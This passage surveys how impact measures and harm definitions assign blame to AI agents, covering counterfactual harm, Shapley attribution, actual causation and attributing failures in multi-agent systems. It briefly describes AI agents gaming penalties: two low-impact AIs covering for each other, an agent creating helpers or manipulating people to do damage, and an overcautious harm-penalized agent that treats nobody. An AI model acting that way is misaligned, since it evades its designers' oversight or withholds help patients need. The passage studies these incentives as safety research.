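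A path-specific objective is therefore not an impact measure, because it doesn't measure how much the agent affects the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues also say that using one differs from keeping that state constant. It is safe only if the state is what they call stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence the state is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A patient's heart is not stable in this sense, since a drug can stop it even if no one is trying to affect it.

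Their second experiment shows the limits of path-specific objectives. It simulates a service that recommends ten types of article to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, which they considered fair to compete for. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and left loyalty unaffected. They didn't stop the drift, though, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens their preferences whether or not the recommender benefits.

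The recanting witness problem arises again when the agent acts over several steps. The ordinary part of the world after the first step affects later rewards directly, by routes the designer wants to keep, and through the delicate state, by routes the designer wants to block. Experiments therefore can't determine the path-specific effect, though a simulator can compute it. For use outside a simulator, Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how the delicate state would change by default, using a trusted policy, a rule about how it usually changes, or the assumption that it stays as it is now.

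These estimates may be wrong, but any of them removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. The method therefore tolerates more error than an impact measure does. Measuring how much of a death came through the heart requires the correct number, but a poor estimate is enough to stop the agent from gaining from the death. The designer still needs a causal graph and has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

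*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, excludes routes by time instead. The agent optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. The paper uses the same criterion to prove that the agent has a control incentive over the current state and its current rewards, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. The designer doesn't have to list the delicate parts of the world, because the agent gains nothing from what happens after the current step. An agent that prescribes the cancer drug would therefore take account of a death a week later only if the overseer expected it and withheld approval.

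## When is a death after treatment a harm done by the treatment?

A patient who dies after taking a drug may have died from the drug or from a disease that it failed to cure. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm in a way that distinguishes these cases. The definition compares how a person fared with how she would have fared under some other action, and counts only the losses.

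### Two treatments with the same death rate

In their example, a disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 20 patients in 100 die.

To find the harm, we have to ask what would have happened to each patient without treatment. Treatment 1 either cures or does nothing, so everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 can kill patients who would have survived untreated, and they make up half of all patients. If its fatal reaction is equally common in those who would have survived and those who would have died, it kills a fifth of the would-be survivors, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

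| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Treatment 1 therefore harms nobody, and treatment 2 harms ten patients in 100. Treatment 2 kills another ten, but they don't count as harmed because the disease would have killed them anyway. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, though they cite no study of doctors' choices.

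### The definition

Let *a* be the action taken, *y* the outcome that followed, and *U* the patient's own utility. The definition also needs a default action *ā*, here "no treatment", and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the patient would have had under it. Leaving out the patient's background characteristics, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

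The sum covers every outcome possible under the default, weighted by its probability given what did happen. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. A patient who died after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm to her is 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, which gives the average of 0.1 again. The maximum sets negative losses to zero before the averaging, so saving one patient doesn't offset the harm to another.

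Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, much as an impact measure subtracts a penalty. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ.

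This penalty doesn't discourage the cure, since a cure doesn't make the patient worse off. But it requires the patient's utility function, and the choice of function determines whether the drug in version (b) of the cancer case harms a patient who had about a year to live. If her utility depends only on whether she is alive after that year, the drug hasn't harmed her. If it depends on how many weeks she lives, she has lost about 51 of them.

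The comparison with a default also separates the agent's effects from the rest of the world's. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises the variance of the return never adds the guaranteed $10, whatever weight it gives the variance. Because its penalty includes the market's fluctuations, it prefers to scale down or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return, though with a small enough λ it will still take the risk of multiplying her investment by 20.

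### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the harm penalty on the dosing of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to data from several randomised trials, and treated no patients themselves. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of symptoms. The utility was this reduction and the default was a dose of zero, so harm meant ending up with worse symptoms than without the drug, and did not include side effects.

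With no harm penalty, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, it fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with 0.2% less effect on symptoms than the best dose has half the expected harm, and one with 2% less effect has a tenth.

Those percentages apply to a small harm. With the model's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is roughly 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10, which is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. The harm figures also depend on the model's assumption about how one person would respond to two different doses, which no trial in the data measured.

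### What a randomised trial leaves open

In a randomised trial of either treatment, 50% of patients would die without it and 20% would die with it. These figures determine the totals in the table below but not the four inner cells. Let *h* be the number of patients in 100 who would survive only without treatment.

| | Would survive treated | Would die treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive untreated** | 50 − *h* | *h* | 50 |
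| **Would die untreated** | 30 + *h* | 20 − *h* | 50 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Any *h* from 0 to 20 fits the trial results. Treatment 1 has *h* = 0 and treatment 2 has *h* = 10. At *h* = 20, everyone who died after treatment would have lived without it. Enrolling more patients makes the totals more precise but doesn't reveal the values in the inner cells, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. Statisticians call the contents of the inner cells the joint distribution of the potential outcomes.

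Kallus, in *What's the Harm?* (2022), works out how much a trial can still tell us. He calls *h*, as a share of the population, the fraction negatively affected. He proves that data can pin it down only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same measured characteristics has the same outcome under one of the two treatments. Otherwise the data give a range. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the survival rates without and with treatment among patients who share the same characteristics. The lowest and highest possible values are

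$$\text{lowest}=\mathbb{E}[\max\{\mu_0-\mu_1,\,0\}],\qquad \text{highest}=\mathbb{E}[\min\{\mu_0,\,1-\mu_1\}]$$

If a group's survival rate falls under treatment, the treatment must have killed a share of the group at least as large as the fall. It can't have killed more people than would have survived without treatment, or more than would have died with it. Without information on people's characteristics, the share killed by the treatment in the trial above is between 0 and min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2, as in the table.

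Measured characteristics narrow the range. Suppose, in an invented extension, that a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups.

| Group | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Lowest harm | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| B | 5% | 85% | 0% | 5% |
| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 10% | 15% |

The overall survival rates haven't changed, but we now know that the treatment kills between 10 and 15 patients in 100 who would otherwise have lived. The test also gives a reason to treat only group B, which raises survival to 90% and limits the harm to at most 2.5% of all patients. Kallus gives a way to estimate such bounds that tends to make the range too wide rather than too narrow when the underlying models are poor. Without a useful blood test, though, a cautious designer who penalises the highest possible harm would still penalise treatments 1 and 2 equally.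 Telling the two treatments apart requires knowledge from outside the trial, for instance that treatment 1 is biologically incapable of killing anyone.

The gap matters for training agents too. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on what the agent did and what happened next, as ordinary rewards do. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in the environment that leads the agent to pick a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains there. The proof requires a default and at least two other actions, none of which is always better than another. The result holds because *h* can change while every death rate stays the same, as in the table, and a factual objective has the same expected value either way. The theorem doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a change.

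### The roulette argument

Some statisticians doubt that anyone should base decisions on *h*, even if they knew it. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine somebody who has to play with a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet, and who may switch to a seven-chamber one. Switching lowers the risk of death from 7/42 to 6/42. If the results of the two guns are independent, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

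| Six chambers | Seven chambers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 |
| Dies | Lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 |

In *The Application Matters*, a May 2026 blog post, Mikhaeil applies a "do no harm" rule that scores a life saved as +1 and a death caused as −2. Switching then scores 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Richens and colleagues' harm penalty has the same problem if the six-chamber gun is the default. The gain in survival is 1/42 and the harm is 5/42, so the penalty rules out switching for any λ above 0.2.

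This result depends partly on the assumption of independence, which *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also makes for this example. The two survival rates alone are consistent with any harm from 0 to 6/42, and switching satisfies the rule if the harm is below 1/42. But independence is the natural assumption for two separate spins, so the result still counts against the rule.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to treating the result of a spin as a fixed fact about the player. They would instead give each player a probability of survival with each gun and compare those probabilities. Switching guns then raises every player's probability of survival by 1/42, so the rule favors the switch. They contrast this with two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The old one fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh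 who have another, unrelated condition. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes would kill particular people, which Gelman and Mikhaeil see as a possible reason to hesitate.

Gelman and Mikhaeil give another example that is harder to classify. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome under either rule is fixed in advance, but the customers it would lose don't differ from the rest in any relevant way. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right model depends on why somebody wanted the asymmetric rule.

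Their remedy can fail to distinguish the treatments in the two-treatment example. If both the course of the disease and the fatal reaction are pure chance, every patient's probability of survival rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under either treatment, so treatment 2 counts as harming nobody. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) generalize this objection in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They show that, under mild conditions, averaging over chance first gives the same recommendations as some ordinary utility that ignores what would have happened otherwise.

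They also defend the original rule by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. About 83% of those released, and 86% of those given bail, are not rearrested before trial. Under independence, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge might still reasonably release people, out of reluctance to do harm by state coercion. The example is less decisive than it looks, because detention is a burden whether or not it leads to a rearrest, and a judge who counted that burden against bail could reach the same decision without any counterfactuals.

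The defence of the rule's logic is stronger. Gelman and Mikhaeil argued that such rules violate the standard axioms of rational choice and so can lead to absurd decisions. Koch and colleagues prove that the rules satisfy those axioms if preferences are over complete descriptions, which include what would have happened under each option. The rules violate the axioms when preferences are only over what actually happens. A person who prefers the six-chamber gun on these grounds is therefore consistent, though most people would still think the choice foolish.

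Koch and colleagues also describe the utilities whose averages a trial can determine. These utilities are additive, meaning that each is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the outcome under only one option. The average of an additive utility depends only on the totals in the two-by-two table. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same totals, so any utility that a trial can evaluate will have the same average for both.

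In the May 2026 post, Mikhaeil doubts that the medical principle was ever about such sums. "First, do no harm" isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and one history traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. A similar line in the Hippocratic writings asks physicians to help, or at least to do no harm. Mikhaeil reads it as a commitment to the individual patient, who should weigh the risks herself. A reader of the post objected to the rule on the grounds that a doctor who withholds a treatment can harm a patient as much as one who gives it.

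### The omission problem

The simple counterfactual account of harm has the opposite problem, because it implies that too many omissions are harms. Suppose Alice owns a set of golf clubs and doesn't give them to Bob, who would have loved them. Bob would have been better off if she had, so the account implies that she harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

Choosing a default action avoids this result. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, then keeping them does no harm. If she runs a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues likewise suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. The default has to come from outside the definition, and in these cases it reflects what people think Alice or the doctor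 owes to others.

The numbers depend heavily on it. The table gives the harm per 100 patients in the two-treatment example, assuming a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

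In the first column, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. It scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so an agent with a λ above 3 treats nobody. Half its patients die, when it could save 30 more in every 100. The measure is meant to protect patients, but it has the same weakness as inaction baselines.

### A default for the outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set a default for the outcome instead of the action. Their default is a level of utility. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

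- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An omission can be a cause, so failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to can be a harm. Alice's failure to give Bob her golf clubs isn't a harm if the default for Bob is life without them. The definition uses a more refined notion of cause than "it wouldn't have happened otherwise" to handle preemption, where one cause acts before another could.

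*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, turns this into a number and applies it to the two treatments, with "cured" as the default level. Treatment 2 now harms 20 patients in 100, because it caused all 20 deaths, including those of the ten patients whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16, because the definition compares each action with every alternative, and 80% of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues prefer this default to one of no treatment, under which withholding all treatment would count as harmless.

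However, their figure of 16 is hard to accept, because none of those patients would have lived without treatment 1, and the doctor could not have known who needed the other one. The figure would also rise if somebody invented a third treatment that would have saved some of the remaining four. In an appendix, *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls the rival definition too permissive and argues that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. It adds that a stricter variant by Beckers and colleagues is nearly the same as the paper's own definition. The variant takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and ignores outcomes above the default utility.

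A default level can be as contentious as a default action. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures her, with a utility of 1, or kills her. Suppose the surgery kills one patient in ten and death has a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so the surgery is less harmful. If she has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the same medicine does no harm and the same surgery does an expected harm of 0.05, so the medicine is less harmful.

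They also consider a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour. She dies, though a doctor would probably have found it. Her family compares her death with the outcome of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the default, and they consider it a merit of their definition that it allows such disagreement. That seems a fair account of how people argue about harm, but an agent with a harm penalty needs the disagreement settled before it can act.

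In version (c) of the cancer case, both definitions count the cure as a harm to the pedestrian, because he would be alive if the agent had withheld the drug, and death is worse than any plausible default. Richens and colleagues allow for a version of their measure that counts only effects along chosen causal paths, so a designer could exclude paths that pass through other people's decisions. The designer would first have to decide how much of the pedestrian's death to attribute to the driver.

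## How is an effect divided among several causes or several agents?

The pedestrian in version (c) would be alive if the agent had withheld the drug, or if the cured patient had taken the bus that day. Attributing the whole death to each cause counts two deaths, although only one person died. Comparing the world with and without an action gives a sensible number for a cause that works alone, but the totals are wrong when causes combine.

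### When either cause is enough, and when it takes both

Suppose two AI agents each give the same patient a different drug, and she dies. Let *A* be 1 if the first agent gives its drug, *B* be 1 if the second agent does, and *D* be 1 if she dies. If either drug alone would have killed her, *D* is 1 whenever *A* or *B* is. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If each drug is safe alone but the combination is deadly, *D* = *A* × *B*.

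| | Either drug kills | Only the combination kills |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of giving both drugs instead of neither | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of the first drug, given the second | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of the second drug, given the first | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each drug | ½ | ½ |

Suppose two agents each give a patient a drug, and the patient dies. If either drug alone was enough to kill, withholding one would not have prevented the death. An impact measure that compares what happened with what would have happened if only that agent had not acted therefore attributes the death to neither agent. If both drugs were needed, the same measure attributes the whole death to each agent.

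The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides an effect into shares that add up to the total. It adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the change it makes when it is added, and averages over all possible orders. If either of two drugs alone is enough to kill, the first one added gets 1 and the other gets 0. If only the combination kills, the second gets 1 and the first gets 0. In both cases, each drug's average share is ½.

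The shares now sum to one death, but they are the same in both columns. In one column, either agent could have saved the patient by holding back, while in the other, neither could have done so alone. An agent therefore can't tell from its Shapley value alone whether it could have prevented the death by itself.

### Why the split is a convention

An equal split between the two drugs is only one of several divisions that are equally consistent with the causal facts. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) works out which divisions are consistent when two causes occur in sequence and the first may influence whether the second occurs. It divides their combined effect into five parts. Two are direct effects, which each cause would have without the other. The other three require both causes. One is the effect that the first cause has by bringing about the second, and two are interaction terms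 for what the causes do together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

With the two drugs, the second agent acts whatever the first one does, so only three parts remain. Writing $y(a,b)$ for the value of *D* when *A* is *a* and *B* is *b*, we get

$$y(1,1)-y(0,0)=\underbrace{[y(1,0)-y(0,0)]}_{\text{first drug}}+\underbrace{[y(0,1)-y(0,0)]}_{\text{second drug}}+\underbrace{[y(1,1)-y(1,0)-y(0,1)+y(0,0)]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

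If either drug alone would kill, the combined effect of taking both is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, where the terms on the right are the effect of each drug alone and their interaction. If only the combination kills, it is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1.

Weitze defines a causal decomposition as one that gives each cause its whole direct effect plus a share, from none to all, of each interaction. If the first drug's share of the interaction is *s*, it gets 1 − *s* of the death when either drug alone would kill, and *s* when only the combination would. Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the first drug's share of the death. The Shapley value sets *s* to ½.

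Weitze also derives the same set of rules from four general conditions, one of which is that a cause with no possible effect gets no credit. These conditions exclude "last-touch" attribution, the marketing practice of crediting a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if that advertisement made no difference. The conditions don't determine the value of *s*.

Weitze therefore recommends reporting the smallest and largest share that any causal decomposition gives to a cause. This range was narrow for an experiment on early childhood programmes, whose design removed most of the joint effects, and wide for a well-known experiment on how the framing of an issue affects people. But an agent with an impact penalty needs one number. Weitze also argues that anyone who can fully specify a decision problem should solve it directly and use attribution only to explain results to others.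 That advice counts against penalising an agent by its share of an effect, because the agent uses the penalty to make decisions.

### Preemption

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. Eve arrives a few minutes later to steal the same clubs and finds them gone. If Alice had stayed home, Eve would have taken them, so Alice's theft makes no difference to whether Bob has his clubs that evening. Most people would still say that Alice caused Bob's loss. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. It differs from overdetermination because only one of the possible causes produces the effect.

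Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that agrees with them. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and undo the event, the outcome doesn't happen.
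- No smaller part of the event is enough to meet the second condition.

Let *A* be 1 if Alice takes the clubs, *R* be 1 if Eve is ready to take them, and *E* be 1 if Eve takes them. Eve takes the clubs if she is ready and Alice hasn't taken them, so E = R × (1 − A). Bob loses his clubs if *A* or *E* is 1. If we set *A* to 0 and solve the equations again, *E* becomes 1 and Bob still loses his clubs. But the definition allows us to hold *E* at its actual value of 0. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft is a cause of his loss. Eve's readiness is not a cause, because Alice still takes the clubs when we set *R* to 0.

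The result depends on the variable *E*. If the model recorded only whether each thief set out to rob Bob and whether Bob lost his clubs, the case would look exactly like the one with two drugs that can each kill. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the two drugs together are a cause of the death, and each drug is only part of that cause. Under the version he and Pearl published in 2005, each drug is a cause, because that version sometimes lets us hold other variables at values they did not have.

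A drug that kills a cancer patient who had a year to live is also a case of preemption, with the cancer in Eve's position. An impact measure that checks whether the patient is alive after a year shows no difference, but the drug is an actual cause of the death because the patient died before the cancer could kill her.

The Shapley value gives less reliable answers here. When we remove Alice's theft to see what it contributed, we can hold Eve's behaviour fixed or let her respond. Weitze calls the resulting averages the exogenous and endogenous Shapley values.

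| What we remove first | Eve's behaviour held fixed | Eve free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's theft | Alice 1, Eve 0 | Alice 0, Eve 1 |
| Eve's (nonexistent) theft | Alice 1, Eve 0 | Alice 1, Eve 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **Alice 1, Eve 0** | **Alice ½, Eve ½** |

If Eve is free to respond, she gets half the blame for a theft she did not commit. Both versions satisfy Weitze's conditions, so those conditions can't settle a case most people find easy.

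Actual causation gives only a yes-or-no answer. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. In an election won by eleven votes to none, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that one vote mattered. If the vote is six to five, each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1. These degrees don't sum to 1, so they don't divide the outcome. But they distinguish the two drug cases, since each agent's responsibility is ½ when either drug alone would kill and 1 when both are needed.

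### Two AIs that cover for each other

Stuart Armstrong applied the problem to AI systems built to have low impact. In his example, each of two AIs would do the other's work if the other were not running. Each compares the actual world with one in which it was never turned on, finds the same work done there, and concludes that it has had no impact. Together they could transform the world without either incurring a penalty. An agent able to build other agents could deliberately create one that would do its work in its absence.

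A designer could instead compare the actual world with one in which neither AI is running. This comparison measures the full impact, and penalizing each AI for all of it would discourage both from causing it. However, it also penalizes an idle AI for whatever the other one does, which gives the idle AI a reason to interfere with the other's work, including the useful part.

Attributing an effect only to its actual causes avoids this, because an idle AI doesn't cause the other's effects. The designer then needs a model detailed enough to record which AI did what, just as Bob's case needed a variable for Eve's theft. Such a model may be feasible for two robots in a warehouse, but it is much harder to build for two programs that edit the same files and act on each other's messages.

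Dividing a penalty among agents according to their Shapley values weakens it as the number of agents grows. Suppose a disaster carries a total penalty of 100 points, any one agent can cause it alone, and each agent gains 1 point by taking part. With two agents, each would lose 50 points, so both have good reason to abstain. With 700 agents, each would lose about 0.14 points, so they would all take part. Shares that add up to the total effect are useful for reporting who did what, but penalties don't need to add up this way, and here they deter better if they don't.

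### Effects that pass through another agent

An agent can also affect an outcome by changing what others do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this with an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. If the AI had suggested treatment E, the patient would have lived. E may be the better treatment, or it might have looked so wrong to the clinician that she would have overridden it with a better one. The total effect of suggesting E is the same in both cases, so judging the AI by that effect could be badly mistaken.

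To isolate the part that goes through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

1. The AI suggests E, and we note what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did, and we note what the AI does from then on.
3. The AI suggests C and goes on as in world 2, but the clinician acts as she did in world 1.

The clinician-specific effect on the patient's survival is the probability that he lives in world 3 minus the probability that he lives in world 2. If the clinician would have rejected E and saved him with her own treatment, she does the same in world 3, and the AI's suggestion has its whole effect through her.

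A path-specific effect, which switches off chosen arrows in the causal graph, can't always isolate one agent's response over several steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a clinician who overrides the AI whenever the patient becomes critical. Suppose E would have made him critical. To isolate the clinician's response, the path-specific effect blocks E's influence on the patient, so she never sees him get worse and the path-specific effect is always zero. The agent-specific effect includes her response because E does make the patient worse in world 1.

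Like the natural direct effect, this quantity combines events from worlds that can't exist together, so we generally can't determine it from data. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means that we can rank each variable's possible values so that raising its chance term never lowers the variable, whatever its causes are. They show that this doesn't restrict which patterns of data a model can produce, so we can't use such data to disprove the assumption. But it is still a strong assumption. For the two treatments in *Counterfactual harm*, it would imply that everyone who survives untreated also survives treatment 2, so a treatment that supposedly harms ten patients in 100 would count as harming none.

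Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment called Graph and in a simulation of sepsis care. They report that much of an action's effect often came through the behaviour of other agents. The measure also gave useful information where the assumption failed, for example about how far the simulated clinician trusted the AI. Real clinicians may respond less consistently than simulated ones. Even an accurate measure of how much the AI contributed to a death through the clinician's response would not settle whether the AI should be held responsible for that part.

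### Intervening acts

Courts often have to decide whether one person should answer for harm that another person helped to bring about. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give the example of a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette, because a free, deliberate and informed act that aims at the harm breaks the causal chain. An ordinary breeze doesn't break it, so if a breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would have caused the forest fire.

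Their rule doesn't quite cover version (c) of the cancer case, because the cured patient chooses freely to drive but doesn't mean to hit anyone. Their treatment of coincidences fits better, under which an unlikely combination of independent events also breaks the causal chain. The cure allowed her to be on the road two years later, but it didn't make her a worse driver. If the drug had left her drowsy and nobody had warned her, the accident would not be a coincidence, and her decision to drive would do little to break the chain between the treatment and the death.

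Weitze's framework can express this disagreement in numbers. Suppose the cure is the first cause, her driving is the second, and her car on that road would kill the pedestrian whether or not she had been treated. The whole combined effect is then an indirect effect of the cure. The exogenous Shapley value gives all of it to the driving, much like a lawyer who thinks the chain of causation is broken. The endogenous value gives half to the cure. If we say instead that she couldn't have driven without the cure, and count driving without it as harmless, the joint effect becomes an interaction and both values split it equally between the cure and the driving. The numbers therefore depend on how we first decide to treat her choice to drive.

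### Clinginess and manipulation

A designer who wants to limit an agent's impact must make the same decision about everyone the agent deals with. Alexander Turner found that both obvious choices give the agent bad incentives.

If the penalty includes everything people do differently because of the agent, the agent can lower its penalty by preventing people from reacting. For example, an agent penalized for the pedestrian's death would gain by keeping its former patients off the roads. Turner calls this clinginess, because the agent holds on to its surroundings and guards against other people's actions and the small indirect effects of its own.

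Krakovna answered that such a penalty need not lead an agent to freeze people in place, since controlling them is also a large effect. The penalty might instead make the agent avoid undue influence. Whether it does depends on how the measure weighs these effects. If people's reactions count for 5 units and locking a door to prevent those reactions counts for 1, the agent gets a smaller penalty by locking the door.

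The alternative is to avoid penalizing the agent for what people choose to do. Turner first tried comparing the agent's plan with a world in which the agent does nothing, but people behave as if they had seen it carry out the plan. A reaction that people could have had anyway then occurs in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose the agent moves a vase to where a man can reach it, and he decides to smash it. In the comparison world he can't reach the vase, so it survives, and the agent is still penalized for his decision.

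Turner's next version uses stepwise inaction as the baseline. By the time the man smashes the vase, it is within his reach in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for his decision. But an agent can exploit this by getting people to do its damage for it. Turner contrasted an agent that forces a man at gunpoint to break a vase with one that does something ordinary, after which the man breaks the vase for his own reasons. Turner doubted that anyone could separate these cases in general without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

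Hart and Honoré's rule separates these two cases, because an act under threat isn't free and so doesn't break the causal chain. But applying it requires judging how free and informed someone's choice was, which is difficult in cases between a threat and an ordinary action. For example, an agent might mislead a patient about a drug's risks, or mention only the facts that favour one choice. Turner guessed that a solution, if one exists, might use something like the Shapley value. The Shapley value alone would not be enough, because the exogenous and endogenous versions differ over whether other people's responses count as effects of the first cause.

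### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Engineers already face a version of this problem, because many AI systems consist of several language-model agents that pass work to each other. When such a system fails, somebody has to find out which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 of these systems into a dataset called Who&When and tested whether language models could identify that agent automatically.

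They look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The test leaves earlier steps as they were and adjusts later steps to be correct. In both of the small cases, this rule gives all the blame to the first agent to go wrong. If either mistake alone would ruin the task, correcting the later one leaves the earlier one in place, so only the earlier one qualifies. If the failure takes both mistakes, correcting either would prevent it, so both qualify and the rule picks the earlier one. The rule is convenient for debugging, but it is a convention, like the Shapley value's equal split.

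Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model as a judge: showing it the whole record at once, showing it one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake. Showing the whole record gave the best accuracy for identifying the agent responsible, at 53.5%, and going step by step gave the best accuracy for identifying the exact step, at 14.2%.

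Results have improved since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart, but an agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the wrong answer. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then labels selected handovers according to whether the receiving agent introduced a mistake, passed one on or repaired one. Finally, it chooses the decisive step from the whole record, and this choice may contradict its labels. The table gives accuracy on Who&When for a judge that doesn't know the correct answer to the task. In the hand-crafted part, all failures come from one system that engineers designed. In the other part, an algorithm assembled the teams of agents.

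| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole record, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Whole record, Jev (2026) | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, Jev (2026) | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

Jev is a decision model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Replacing GPT-4o with Jev, without BLADE, gave most of the improvement in finding the step. Adding BLADE found the correct step in four more of the 58 hand-crafted failures, but a simple binary search with Jev did equally well on them.

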